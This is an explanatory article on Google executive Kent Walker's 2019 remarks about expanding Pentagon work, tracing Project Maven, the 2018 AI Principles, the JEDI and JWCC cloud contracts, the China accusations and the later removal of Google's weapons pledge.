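# Kent Walker's 2019 statement that Google was "eager to do more" with the Pentagon

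## Google's work for the Pentagon before the remarks

On 5 November 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security that Google was "eager to do more" with the Pentagon. Seventeen months earlier, Google had announced that it would give up its most prominent Pentagon AI project, Project Maven, after thousands of its staff objected. It had then published rules for its AI work that excluded weapons. Since then, a general, a senator and several other public figures had accused the company of abandoning the US military while doing business in China.

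### Walker and his hosts

Walker, Google's general counsel, was in charge of its legal and compliance affairs, its dealings with governments and its content policies, according to a speaker's biography, Privacy Conference 2018's *Kent Walker*. He joined Google in 2006 and, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Kent Walker*, oversaw the creation of its AI Principles in 2018. Those principles limited the help Google could offer the Pentagon.

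The host was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress established in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The member presiding at a later US House hearing described its mandate as finding ways to advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, who numbered fifteen in July 2019 (NSCAI, 2019).

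Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, since 2016, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The commission's list of members, which the privacy group EPIC (2020) filed in a lawsuit over the commission's records, described Schmidt as "Technical Advisor to Alphabet", Google's parent company. He left Alphabet's board in June 2019 but kept $5.3 billion of its shares and a $1-a-year post as an adviser, according to a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer as *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’*. Critics alleged that he put Google's financial interests first in his defence work. Schmidt replied that he had followed the rules on conflicts of interest.

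The vice chairman, Robert Work, had founded Project Maven when he was deputy secretary of defense, and he had publicly criticised Google for leaving it.

### Project Maven

Robert Work set up Project Maven, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, by memo in April 2017. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Twenty-one analysts worked full time on the output of one sensor system, Gorgon Stare, and got through about 15 percent of it, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

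Project Maven used computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Government analysts cleaned and labelled stored footage, and developers used the labelled examples to train neural networks. The trained software then marked objects in new footage that fell into any of 38 classes, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reported that Col. Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He also said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is close to what Google's staff later feared.

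Google joined the Pentagon's Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Most Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018, and *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made it public that March. A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

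That description probably understated Google's part. The staff who objected called the product a "customized AI surveillance engine", and EFF, a digital rights group, read their letter as implying that Google had also lent expertise and engineers. Executives also played down the money, telling staff that the contract was worth $9 million while the company internally expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

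People inside Google disagreed about how far a supplier is responsible for what its customer does with its technology. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees who signed a protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, accepted that this ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that the military, as the customer, could easily use the software for those tasks once it had it (South Asia Citizens Wire, 2018, *Our employer shouldn't be in the business of war*). Some drones did rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people for missile strikes, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*. Managers also defended the contract as support for "our" military, which did not always persuade staff in other countries,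 according to Kowitt (2019) in *Inside Google's Civil War*. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, resigned over it.

The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven at once, and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018. The number had passed 4,000 by the start of June and eventually reached nearly 5,000, about 7 percent of a workforce of some 70,000. Around a dozen people resigned.

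Google partly met the first demand. On 1 June 2018, Greene told her division that the contract would continue until it expired in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later, Greene addressed cancellation in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts."

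The petition's influence on the decision is debatable. Pichai said later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum", and explained that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. That explanation is compatible with the petition having mattered, since many of Google's leading AI researchers were also worried. Walker later told the NSCAI conference that the decision concerned one "discrete contract" and did not reflect a wider unwillingness to work with the Pentagon.

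### The 2018 AI Principles

The second demand got its answer on 7 June 2018, when Pichai published the AI Principles. Most of the text sets out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A shorter list follows, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". There Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
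2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause injury to people or "directly facilitate" it.
3. Technologies that break "internationally accepted norms" in the way they collect or use information for surveillance.
4. Technologies with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, as the Office of Senator Markey (2025) noted in a letter of protest.

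Directly below the list, Pichai wrote that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said that the company would actively look for more ways to help. The principles therefore allowed new defence contracts, provided that the work fell outside the four exclusions. Walker's offer of November 2019 was consistent with that text.

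The signatories had asked for a broader pledge that covered Google's contractors and all "warfare technology", which would include much that is not a weapon. The weapons pledge depended on a judgement about principal purpose, which could be hard to make for work like Maven. Software that labels a truck in a video does not itself injure anyone, but if an analyst then passes the truck's position to a strike team, someone has to decide whether the software "directly" facilitated the injury. Pichai did not mention Maven in his text or say whether the pledge ruled it out. Greene, writing the same day, described the contract as low-resolution object identification with saving lives as its "overarching intent", and promised to complete it in a way consistent with the principles. Google apparently believed that the remaining work could continue under the new rules.

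Google decided each case itself. The principles listed factors that the company would weigh, including how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. They named no outside body to review Google's decisions. Greene also conceded that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

### The handover of Maven

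In an email to staff in early 2019, obtained by The Intercept, Walker repeated that Google would not renew the contract, which was nearing its end. He said another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" to support some of the workloads. Walker specified that this meant the basic computing service and excluded Google's Cloud AI products. He wrote that the new vendor had passed Google's internal ethics review, and that Google had worked with the Pentagon to keep the transition in line with its principles and contractual commitments.

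Google was leaving the development of Maven's image recognition, but its servers would still run part of the project. The distinction mattered under the AI Principles, which treated general-purpose tools differently from custom ones. For the people who had signed the letter, it was a poor outcome. They had written that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", and a third party would now do the work on Google's machines. The email did not specify which workloads these were or how Google would be paid, and when The Intercept asked, a spokesperson only quoted from the email again. Employees and outsiders could not check whether Google continued to provide only a basic service.

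Walker closed the email by repeating Pichai's offer that Google would keep exploring work with the military in cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care. About eight months later, he made substantially the same points in his remarks to NSCAI.

### JEDI and the charge over China

By then Google had dropped out of the competition for a much larger Pentagon contract. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, was to move the department's data to a commercial cloud. Greene's division had pursued it during the Maven dispute. On 8 October 2018, four days before the deadline, Google said it would not bid. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". The spokesperson also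 said that parts of the work were outside Google's government security certifications.

The second reason was a serious obstacle by itself. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle government data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances. Google had also wanted the Pentagon to split the contract among several suppliers instead of choosing one, according to *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018). With a weak chance of winning, Google had good reason to withdraw whatever its principles required, so JEDI is poor evidence of how strictly it applied them. To Washington, though, this was Google's second exit from Pentagon work within five months, and Google had put ethics first among its reasons.

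Robert Work had begun the criticism of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven on 26 June 2018, at a defence technology conference. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported him saying that the Pentagon had picked video analysis for its first AI project because it seemed the "least objectionable" option. He accepted that Maven might lead to people being killed, but said it might also save 500 Americans or 500 allies. In his view, employees who ignored that had created a "moral hazard" for themselves. Speakers on a later panel questioned this reasoning. Heather Roff of Cambridge University said that counting lives saved obscures the later effects of a technology, including the help it may give to other countries.

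Work's other argument, which lasted longer, concerned the AI research centre Google had opened in China the year before. China follows a policy of "civil-military fusion", under which its army has ties to every major company and university. Work therefore expected the Chinese military to use whatever the centre produced, Breaking Defense reported. The reports of his speech cite no specific Google research that had reached the Chinese army. Google was also still seeking business from the Pentagon. The month before the speech, its representatives had handed out sales sheets at a special-operations trade fair in Florida.

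At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 March 2019, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Defense Department while doing work in China that helped the Chinese government. According to the transcript in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), Patrick Shanahan, the acting secretary of defense (not Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Maven's director), answered that nobody had used the word "refuse" to him, though he did see "a lack of willingness" to support the department's programmes. Gen. Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, first called the gain to the Chinese military indirect, then corrected himself and called it "more of a direct benefit", without naming a project. A week later he told an audience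 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that a company doing business in China typically has to host a Communist Party cell, through which its intellectual property reaches the Chinese military. He said his complaint was about American technology firms generally, and Nextgov's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019) took its headline from that remark.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, President Trump wrote on Twitter that "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U.S." He then met Pichai together with Dunford. On 28 March, Hawley wrote to Pichai to demand a public explanation, and his office published the letter as *Senator Hawley Calls on Google to Publicly Address Its Partnership with China* (2019). He pointed to the Beijing centre and to Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google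 had been developing for the Chinese market. Dragonfly did more damage than the research centre because it suggested that Google had scruples about working for the Pentagon but not about building a censored product for China. Google had moved the project's staff to other work by the end of 2018, but did not say that it had ended the project until July 2019.

That same month the investor Peter Thiel, a Trump supporter and a director of Facebook, made the charge most harshly. Opening a conservative conference in Washington, he called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous", citing its search plans in China and the lapsed Maven contract. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask whether foreign intelligence agencies had "infiltrated" Google's management or its AI research. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts* contains no evidence of such infiltration.

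## What Walker said on 5 November 2019 and how it was received

### The panel

Walker shared the stage with two men who also wanted to move past the dispute over Project Maven. Eric Schmidt, whose commission was hosting the conference, had run Google and still advised its parent company. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan had led Maven while Google worked on it and now directed the Joint AI Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up a year earlier to spread the use of AI across the department. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* described the session as an "unlikely lovefest" and reported that Schmidt told the audience he wanted to "put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley would not work with the military. The press accounts mention no critic of Maven on the stage.

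An official recording of the panel probably exists. DVIDS's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2019), a page on the US military's media service, has a 38-minute, 48-second video titled "Lunch Keynote: AI National Security and the Public-Private Partnership". The date and subject fit, but the page lists no speakers, and Breaking Defense placed the panel in the morning. A second video, DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Speaks at AI Public Conference* (2019), went up 16 minutes earlier. Its caption names Shanahan and the venue, a hotel on Capitol Hill, but not Walker.

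### "Eager to do more"

Walker said it had been "frustrating to hear concerns around our commitment to national security and defense", and that he wanted to set the record straight. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* interpreted this as a response to Peter Thiel and Josh Hawley, who had attacked Google over China that year.

The phrase that made the headlines followed Walker's description of Google's existing projects with the JAIC and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Defense One's transcription, he said that as Google took on projects of that kind, "we are eager to do more", and that the company was actively seeking further certifications. Defense One explained that these would let Google provide cloud services for classified data, among other things. Walker was therefore offering to extend a kind of work that Google already did, and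 he said elsewhere in the session that this work did not include weapons.

Breaking Defense made the phrase a complete sentence in its headline, "We're Eager To Do More", which sounds more open-ended. It quotes Walker as "committed to the cause of national defense", while Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*, published a week later, quotes him as "committed to the defense of the United States". These quotations may be two remarks or two versions of one, but the offer is the same either way.

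Whether an outlet mentioned the limit on weapons mattered more. Roll Call put the limit in its first sentence, and Defense One put it directly under the headline. Fox News retold Defense One's story but omitted the limit, so its readers learned that Google wanted more Pentagon contracts but not that it had ruled some out.

The certifications got less attention than the phrase "eager to do more", though they were the more concrete part of the offer. A lack of certifications had been one of Google's two stated reasons for leaving the JEDI cloud competition in 2018. Higher certifications would remove that reason for future contracts and leave only the AI Principles as a ground for refusing. They would also allow Google to take on classified projects, which most of its staff could not inspect because they had no security clearance.

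### The work Google already had

Walker said that Google was working with the JAIC on projects "from cybersecurity to healthcare to business automation". Its work for DARPA included trying to make AI less brittle, meaning less likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and to detect deepfakes, or fabricated videos and images of real people. A third DARPA project aimed to keep computer hardware improving as chips fell behind the pace of Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors doubles about every two years. Walker also said that Google was "priming the pump" for work on modelling and simulation, training, and recruiting.

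Little of this was new. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, had described the deepfake and hardware projects in March, according to C4ISRNET's *Forget Project Maven* (2019). He said Google had chosen to focus on "defensive AI", which protects systems against malicious AI programs. That same month, while President Trump was accusing Google of helping China's military, a Google spokesperson listed cybersecurity, recruiting and health care as areas of its Pentagon work, IEEE Spectrum reported. Sundar Pichai had named most of the same fields when he published the AI Principles in June 2018. These earlier statements support Kent Walker's claim that Google had never stopped working with the department, and they mean that his speech announced less of a change than some of the coverage suggested.

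Reporters recorded no contract names or values from the panel, so his list shows the range of Google's defence work but not its size. Some categories were also broad. Simulation and training products, for example, can prepare troops for combat without being weapons. Walker's limit would allow them, but the employees who wrote to Pichai in 2018 wanted Google out of "warfare technology" altogether.

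### Maven as a "discrete contract"

Explaining the Maven decision, Walker said Google had been right to "press the reset button" until it could develop its AI principles, internal standards and review processes. He added that the decision was "focused on a discrete contract, not a broader statement about our willingness" to work with the Defense Department.

The second part is accurate in that Google did keep other Pentagon projects, but Maven was not the only contract it had given up. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven* noted that the company had also left the JEDI competition, reportedly over ethical concerns about the department's use of AI. Leaving JEDI is weak evidence that Google was generally unwilling to work with the Pentagon, but it makes Maven harder to present as a single exception. The accounts of the panel do not show Walker addressing the JEDI withdrawal.

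The word "reset" suggested that Google had withdrawn from Maven only until it had rules and could then resume such work. Google published its rules six days after telling staff that it would not renew Maven, but when Walker spoke seventeen months later, it had still not said whether they allowed work like Maven. Defense One noted that Walker "stopped short" of saying Google would return to the project.

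### China

Walker answered the charge over China by saying that Google did little there. Many of its competitors had significant AI operations in the country, he said, but Google had chosen to "scope our operations in China very carefully", limiting them to advertising and support for an open-source platform. He traced this caution to 2010, when the company lost some of its intellectual property in cyberattacks from China.

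This answered a worry about theft better than it answered Robert Work's argument. Breaking Defense remarked that neither advertising nor open-source research is an especially tempting target for spies. But Work was concerned that the Chinese army could use whatever Google's researchers in China produced, and anyone can use open-source software without stealing it. Walker could have replied that the army could get such software wherever Google wrote it, but there is no report that he did.

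The evidence favoured Google. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told IEEE Spectrum earlier in the year that there did not seem to be definitive evidence of a direct benefit to Chinese military technology. She was relying on open sources, which could not rule out such a benefit. Breaking Defense and Roll Call mentioned Dragonfly, the censored search project, but neither quoted Walker on it.

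### Lip-reading as an example of caution

Walker described a project to teach computers to read lips as an example of how Google handled risky technology. Breaking Defense reported that Google had reviewed the project until it was confident the technology could help deaf people in one-on-one conversations but could not work for long-range surveillance. Walker also mentioned safeguards for facial recognition.

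Lip-reading was a reasonable example because the technology was powerful and the danger was obvious. In *Efforts to acknowledge the risks of new AI technology*, Metz described a system from two Alphabet laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, that got about 40 percent of words wrong on videos the researchers had collected. Professional lip-readers missed about 86 percent. A system that outperforms professionals could be valuable to anyone who has video of people talking but no sound. The review seems to have had some effect. According to WinBuzzer, Walker had written in an earlier progress report on the principles that Google had completed 100 reviews and that some had led to changes in its research on visual speech recognition.

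The example was weaker as evidence for outsiders. Google carried out the review itself, and Walker gave no test results or distances that would let the audience judge its conclusion. Cameras and models also improve, so a system that fails at long range one year may work a few years later.

The example also implied a stricter standard than the one Google had applied to Maven. According to Walker, the reviewers of the lip-reading technology considered what someone could do with it, whatever its makers intended. When Google defended Maven in 2018, it stressed the software's intended use. Under the lip-reading standard, Google would also have had to consider that software that finds vehicles in drone footage could be used to find targets.

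### His reasons for staying out of weapons

Walker kept to the weapons pledge but gave practical reasons for it. "It's a nascent technology," he said in Defense One's account, and Google wanted to be "very, very careful" about applying AI there. He said this was "not an area that we're pursuing, given our background". Breaking Defense quoted him similarly: "We recognize the limits of our experience in that area."

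Both reasons can stop applying, because a nascent technology matures and a company that lacks experience can hire people who have it or work with a partner. The weapons pledge in the 2018 text mentions neither the state of the technology nor Google's skills and, unlike the entry on overall harm, does not weigh benefits against risks. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) called the principles a "charter". Someone reading that charter would think Google had ruled out weapons on principle, while someone listening at the conference could conclude that Google was not ready for them yet.

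A few spoken sentences can support only limited conclusions. Walker was sitting next to a general, before an audience that included weapons buyers, and telling them that Google thought such work wrong would have defeated the purpose of the panel. Citing Google's limited experience was the polite way to decline. He may also have had moral objections, and nothing he said withdrew the pledge. Still, he was the company's top lawyer and had overseen the writing of the principles, and he publicly gave reasons that Google could later say no longer applied.

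The employees who had opposed Maven, however, objected to Google being "in the business of war", and more experience with weapons would have strengthened that objection.

### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

Walker also praised five AI principles that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended to the Pentagon the week before. He called the board's report a "thoughtful document" in line with Google's own guidelines but with more emphasis on process. He said it spent a couple of pages on the principles and a long section on putting them into practice, which he thought was what large organisations needed. Shanahan agreed that the principles were a good starting point. He said they had taken 15 months of work and public hearings, and he did not expect China or Russia ever to do the same.

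Schmidt chaired that board as well as the commission, so Walker was endorsing the work of a man who sat beside him. Walker also did not address the main difference between the two documents. The board was advising an armed force, which uses weapons, on how to use AI ethically, whereas Google's principles set out what it would refuse to build as a supplier. The two documents could be consistent on testing and oversight and still conflict over whether Google should take a particular contract.

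### Shanahan's account of Maven

Shanahan said that Google had worked to the end of its contract and delivered products his team was "very pleased with", and that he had received strong support from its senior leaders down to its engineers. Some of those engineers had come to feel "a little bit ostracized" because colleagues criticised them for working with the military. According to Roll Call, the Pentagon had gone to Google because it did not want to "reinvent the wheel" and thought the company had the best people in machine learning.

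He thought the problem was communication. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said. He said "wild stories" had spread about what Maven did, until the word "controversial" seemed permanently attached to its name. He called the episode a "canary in a coal mine" and said it would have happened to another company sooner or later. He was glad it had come before a crisis in which the Pentagon needed help.

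Reporters differed on whom he blamed for the silence. In Defense One's account, Google "made a strategic decision" not to discuss its role and was not fully open with its own employees. Breaking Defense likewise reported him saying that the government had been willing to talk and Google had been reluctant. FedScoop, however, wrote that neither Google nor the department had paid attention to how the public saw the project.

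Google's internal handling of Maven supports the charge of secrecy, but openness would not have settled the dispute. The employees who signed the letter had accepted Google's assurances about the software's immediate uses and still objected to what the military could do with it later. Shanahan came close to conceding this when he said that the only people who still found Maven controversial were "some people who just don't like what we're doing".

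Walker was most emphatic about Project Maven: "It was not a weapons project. It is not a weapons project." FedScoop observed that the project's official name, which begins with "Algorithmic Warfare", suggested otherwise. Breaking Defense's reporter raised a more serious objection, writing that Maven analysed video from unarmed drones but "of course, that analysis could detect targets for other forces to strike".

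Both statements can be true, which left Google's pledge unclear about work like Maven. Google could have taken up such work again without breaking its rules if Shanahan was right about how to classify Maven, but not if finding a target counts as directly facilitating an injury. Walker was on stage while Shanahan made his case, but no report records him agreeing or disagreeing.

Shanahan did not put all the blame on the technology companies. He said Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, the dispute over Apple's encryption and the slow pace of military purchasing had driven the two sides apart. Some employees saw no compelling reason to work with the Defense Department, he said, and for those who did, "we don't make it easy for them". Walker reminded the audience that Silicon Valley had built on government technologies such as radar, the internet and GPS.

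### The press

The defence and technology press mostly treated the remarks as a reconciliation. Defense One's headline said Google wanted more work, while Inside Cybersecurity's headline, *Google executive says company is 'committed' to working with Defense Dept*, quoted a different word from the same speech. FedScoop led with Shanahan's canary remark and covered Walker in the second half of its story.

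Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Defense One that Google wanted to "turn the page after the Project Maven controversy". He thought the comments seemed to show "an evolution of thinking at Google" and that more cooperation on AI might soon follow. He was probably right about what Google wanted. There is less evidence that its thinking had evolved, since both the fields of work and the limit on weapons dated from June 2018. The change was in Google's willingness to advertise its military work, which Walker did on a stage in Washington beside the general who had run Maven.

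There was little sceptical comment. ArnoldIT's *The Google Will Pursue the Pentagon* (2019), a post on a technology blog, remarked that Google could not pass up the "(lucrative) chance" to work with the military. The sharpest criticism in print came from the reporters who added Dragonfly and the point about targets to their accounts of the panel.

Jack Poulson, founder of the group Tech Inquiry, had written a petition on a related subject before the panel, so it was not a response to Walker. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI replied publicly to the petition around the time Schmidt spoke there on 28 October. About 50 people signed it, roughly a dozen of them Google engineers, according to VentureBeat's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019).

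### Google's employees

No direct response to the speech from Google's employees is on record, whereas in 2018 thousands signed a letter about a single contract. Employees may have seen nothing new in Walker's list, or they may have been occupied with a conflict inside the company, but there is no evidence to decide between these explanations.

That conflict became public on 22 November, when employees rallied outside a Google office in San Francisco. VentureBeat counted more than 100 people, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV put the number at roughly 200. They demanded that Google reinstate Laurence Berland and Rebecca Rivers, whom it had placed on leave. Berland had protested against YouTube's handling of hate speech. Rivers had started a petition in August against bidding for Department of Homeland Security contracts, while one of the department's agencies, Customs and Border Protection,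 was testing a Google cloud product. Google said it was investigating access to confidential documents and other information that had made some employees feel unsafe. Both employees said the questioning had focused on their activism.

Military work was one of several grievances behind the rally, and neither report connects the rally with Walker's remarks. The following week Google fired Berland, Rivers and two others for what it called violations of its data-security policies.

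The dispute affected who could monitor Google's defence work. Employees had forced the argument over Maven by finding out about the project and objecting to it. In November 2019 Google replaced its weekly all-hands meeting with a monthly one about business and strategy, and Berland told the rally that the old meeting had at least given staff "the chance to ask the questions". Rivers defended her petition on similar grounds, saying people have "a right to know what their work is being used for".

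## From new defence contracts to the removal of the weapons pledge, 2020 to 2025

Google did win more Pentagon work after Walker's speech, and the first new contracts were of the kind he had described.

### The contracts of 2020 and after

In May 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an office that brings commercial technology into the US military, chose Google to help protect its network. Google Cloud (2020) announced a system that would let the unit run software on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds from one console, monitor its network in real time and control who had access. The deal was a one-year pilot, according to FedScoop's *Google reinserts itself into DOD cloud conversation with DIU pilot contract*, and the unit also ran pilots with Zscaler and McAfee. FedScoop's *DIU selects Google Cloud for cloud management contract* reported that the unit chose Google over both and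 gave it a production contract, which other parts of the Defense Department might later build on.

In September 2020 the same unit chose Google to supply microscopes that overlay AI-generated information on tissue samples to help military doctors detect cancer. The JAIC, whose director had shared the stage with Walker, provided money and expertise, according to Google Cloud (2020). The first version was for research only. The Defense Innovation Unit's *AI-Enabled Microscopes Demonstrate the Potential for More Timely and Accurate Cancer Detection* (2023) reported that pathologists made more accurate diagnoses with AI assistance.

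After cybersecurity and health care, the third field on Walker's list of work for the JAIC was business automation. The nearest match is a trial of Google's office software, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) gave to some of its scientists and engineers. Google also took on maintenance, which Walker had not mentioned. The Air Force used Google's cloud to help maintain aircraft, and testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2022 described a Navy project in which Google's software searched aerial images of ships for rust. When it found some, it alerted an analyst, who could schedule a repair.

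The Navy project was technically close to Maven. Both used software to search aerial images for certain kinds of object and pass the results to a person. The cancer microscope used TensorFlow, the toolkit Google had supplied for Maven. The projects differed mainly in what the customer would do with the results. A rule about purpose works well enough here, because Google knew what each system was for. None of these projects breached the weapons pledge.

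### Security authorisations

Google also obtained the certifications that Walker had said it was seeking. The Pentagon sorts data into "impact levels" and authorises suppliers to host it level by level. Daniels announced in *Google Cloud achieves new public sector authorizations* that Google had reached Impact Level 4, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. GovConWire's *Google Cloud eyes participation in DOD enterprise cloud program* dates that announcement to 3 November 2021. Level 5, which adds mission-critical information and national security systems data, followed on 6 December 2022, according to *Announcing Google Cloud support for Impact Level 5 (IL5) workloads* (Palmer and Manfra, 2022).

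Google next gained approval to host classified data. In *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, Palmer announced that the approval covered Top Secret work for the Pentagon and both Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies. On 28 May 2025 Google added Impact Level 6 authorization, which covers the Pentagon's Secret data (Palmer, 2025).

For the Top Secret work, Google supplied an "air-gapped" cloud, cut off from outside networks, which the agencies could run themselves. Palmer gave mild examples of the data it might hold: personnel records, maps, warnings of cyber threats and translation for humanitarian efforts. But the product also included tools that customers could use to build their own machine-learning models. An agency could therefore train a model on a closed system for a purpose unknown to Google, and Google employees without clearances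 would have no way to find out.

By then Google had a division for government sales, which it launched in June 2022 (Kurian, 2022, *Introducing Google Public Sector*). Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, later called it the only Google division devoted to a single industry, according to MeriTalk.

### The bid for the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, the cloud contract Google had declined to bid for in 2018, after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft. It announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which several suppliers would share. The New York Times reported in early November that Google was pursuing the new contract aggressively. Google's cloud unit had declared the work a "Code Yellow", an internal status that let it move engineers onto the project.

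The Alphabet Workers Union, which had about 800 members, wrote on Twitter that "Workers will fight this—& we will win again", and some employees mocked the plan on internal forums. *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) also quoted Michael Brown, the director of the DIU, who thought Google's managers would be harder to sway this time. Brown said they had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 by a vocal group that was smaller than the number of veterans and their families at the company. About 4,000 people had signed the 2018 petition, some 4 percent of the workforce by Carpenter's count, and about 5 percent of employees were veterans or serving members of the military, so the numbers are roughly comparable. Carpenter pointed out, however, that some veterans might oppose the contract too.

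At an all-staff meeting on 11 November 2021, Sundar Pichai read aloud a question about JWCC that had collected almost 1,000 votes in the system employees used to choose topics. The question included a reminder that Google had stayed out of JEDI because of its AI Principles, followed by "What changed? What is the bid about and why is it ok?" NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, a CNBC story based on audio of the meeting, reported that Kurian, apparently reading from a script, replied that there would be "many areas" where Google could help "with no conflict to Google's AI principles".

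Kurian's main argument was that JWCC was structured differently from JEDI. JEDI would have gone to a single supplier, and he wrote in a blog post that day that some of its projects would have been "incompatible with Google's AI Principles". Under JWCC, the Pentagon would issue separate task orders to a group of suppliers, and Google could decline to bid on any that broke its rules, according to Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021). Kurian added that Google had lacked the security clearances for JEDI but could now meet the requirements at several levels.

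This was a good answer to "What changed?" Google had wanted the Pentagon to split JEDI in 2018, so Kurian had not invented the point to suit the new bid. But it was less reassuring about whether the bid was acceptable. If parts of JEDI would have broken the principles, the Pentagon would probably want similar work under JWCC, and Google would have to recognise and refuse each such order. Kurian proposed no outside check on those decisions. He also acknowledged that Google knew "very little about the specifics", since the Pentagon had not yet issued its request for proposals.

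He said the cloud might be used, for example, to store personnel and medical records and to analyse recruitment. He also listed "advanced cloud solutions beyond storage or basic analytics", a phrase that could cover almost any use. He accepted that "not every Googler will agree with this decision."

The Pentagon invited Google to bid the same month. On 7 December 2022, a day after the Level 5 announcement, it gave contracts to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) described a system for unclassified, secret and top-secret data that would be a "backbone for the Pentagon's modern war operations". Those operations would rely heavily on drones and satellites, and the military needed to get intelligence from them to troops on the ground quickly. This use is very different from handling personnel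 records, but both descriptions could be accurate for a contract this broad.

The four companies could receive up to $9 billion between them, but the Pentagon guaranteed each only $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. The award therefore made Google eligible for a great deal of military work but did not show how much it would do, or what kind.

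### A rule about purpose and a service with many purposes

The weapons pledge required Google to judge a technology's principal purpose or implementation. This is easy for missile guidance software, but storage and computing power have no comparable purpose, because a customer can keep medical records and drone footage on the same servers.

The principles also applied only to AI, so they arguably did not cover renting ordinary servers to the Pentagon, even if the servers held information about targets. Google had made a similar distinction when it handed over Maven in 2019, but the distinction was harder to maintain for a modern cloud service that included tools for building AI models.

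In 2018 Google had published factors for judging technologies with several uses. Two of them favoured bidding for JWCC, because the service was a general-purpose tool and three other companies were selling much the same thing. Two others weighed against it, because a cloud for the whole US military would have a large impact and could easily be adapted to a harmful use. Google had not said how to balance the factors, so it could have decided either way and still claimed to have followed its rules.

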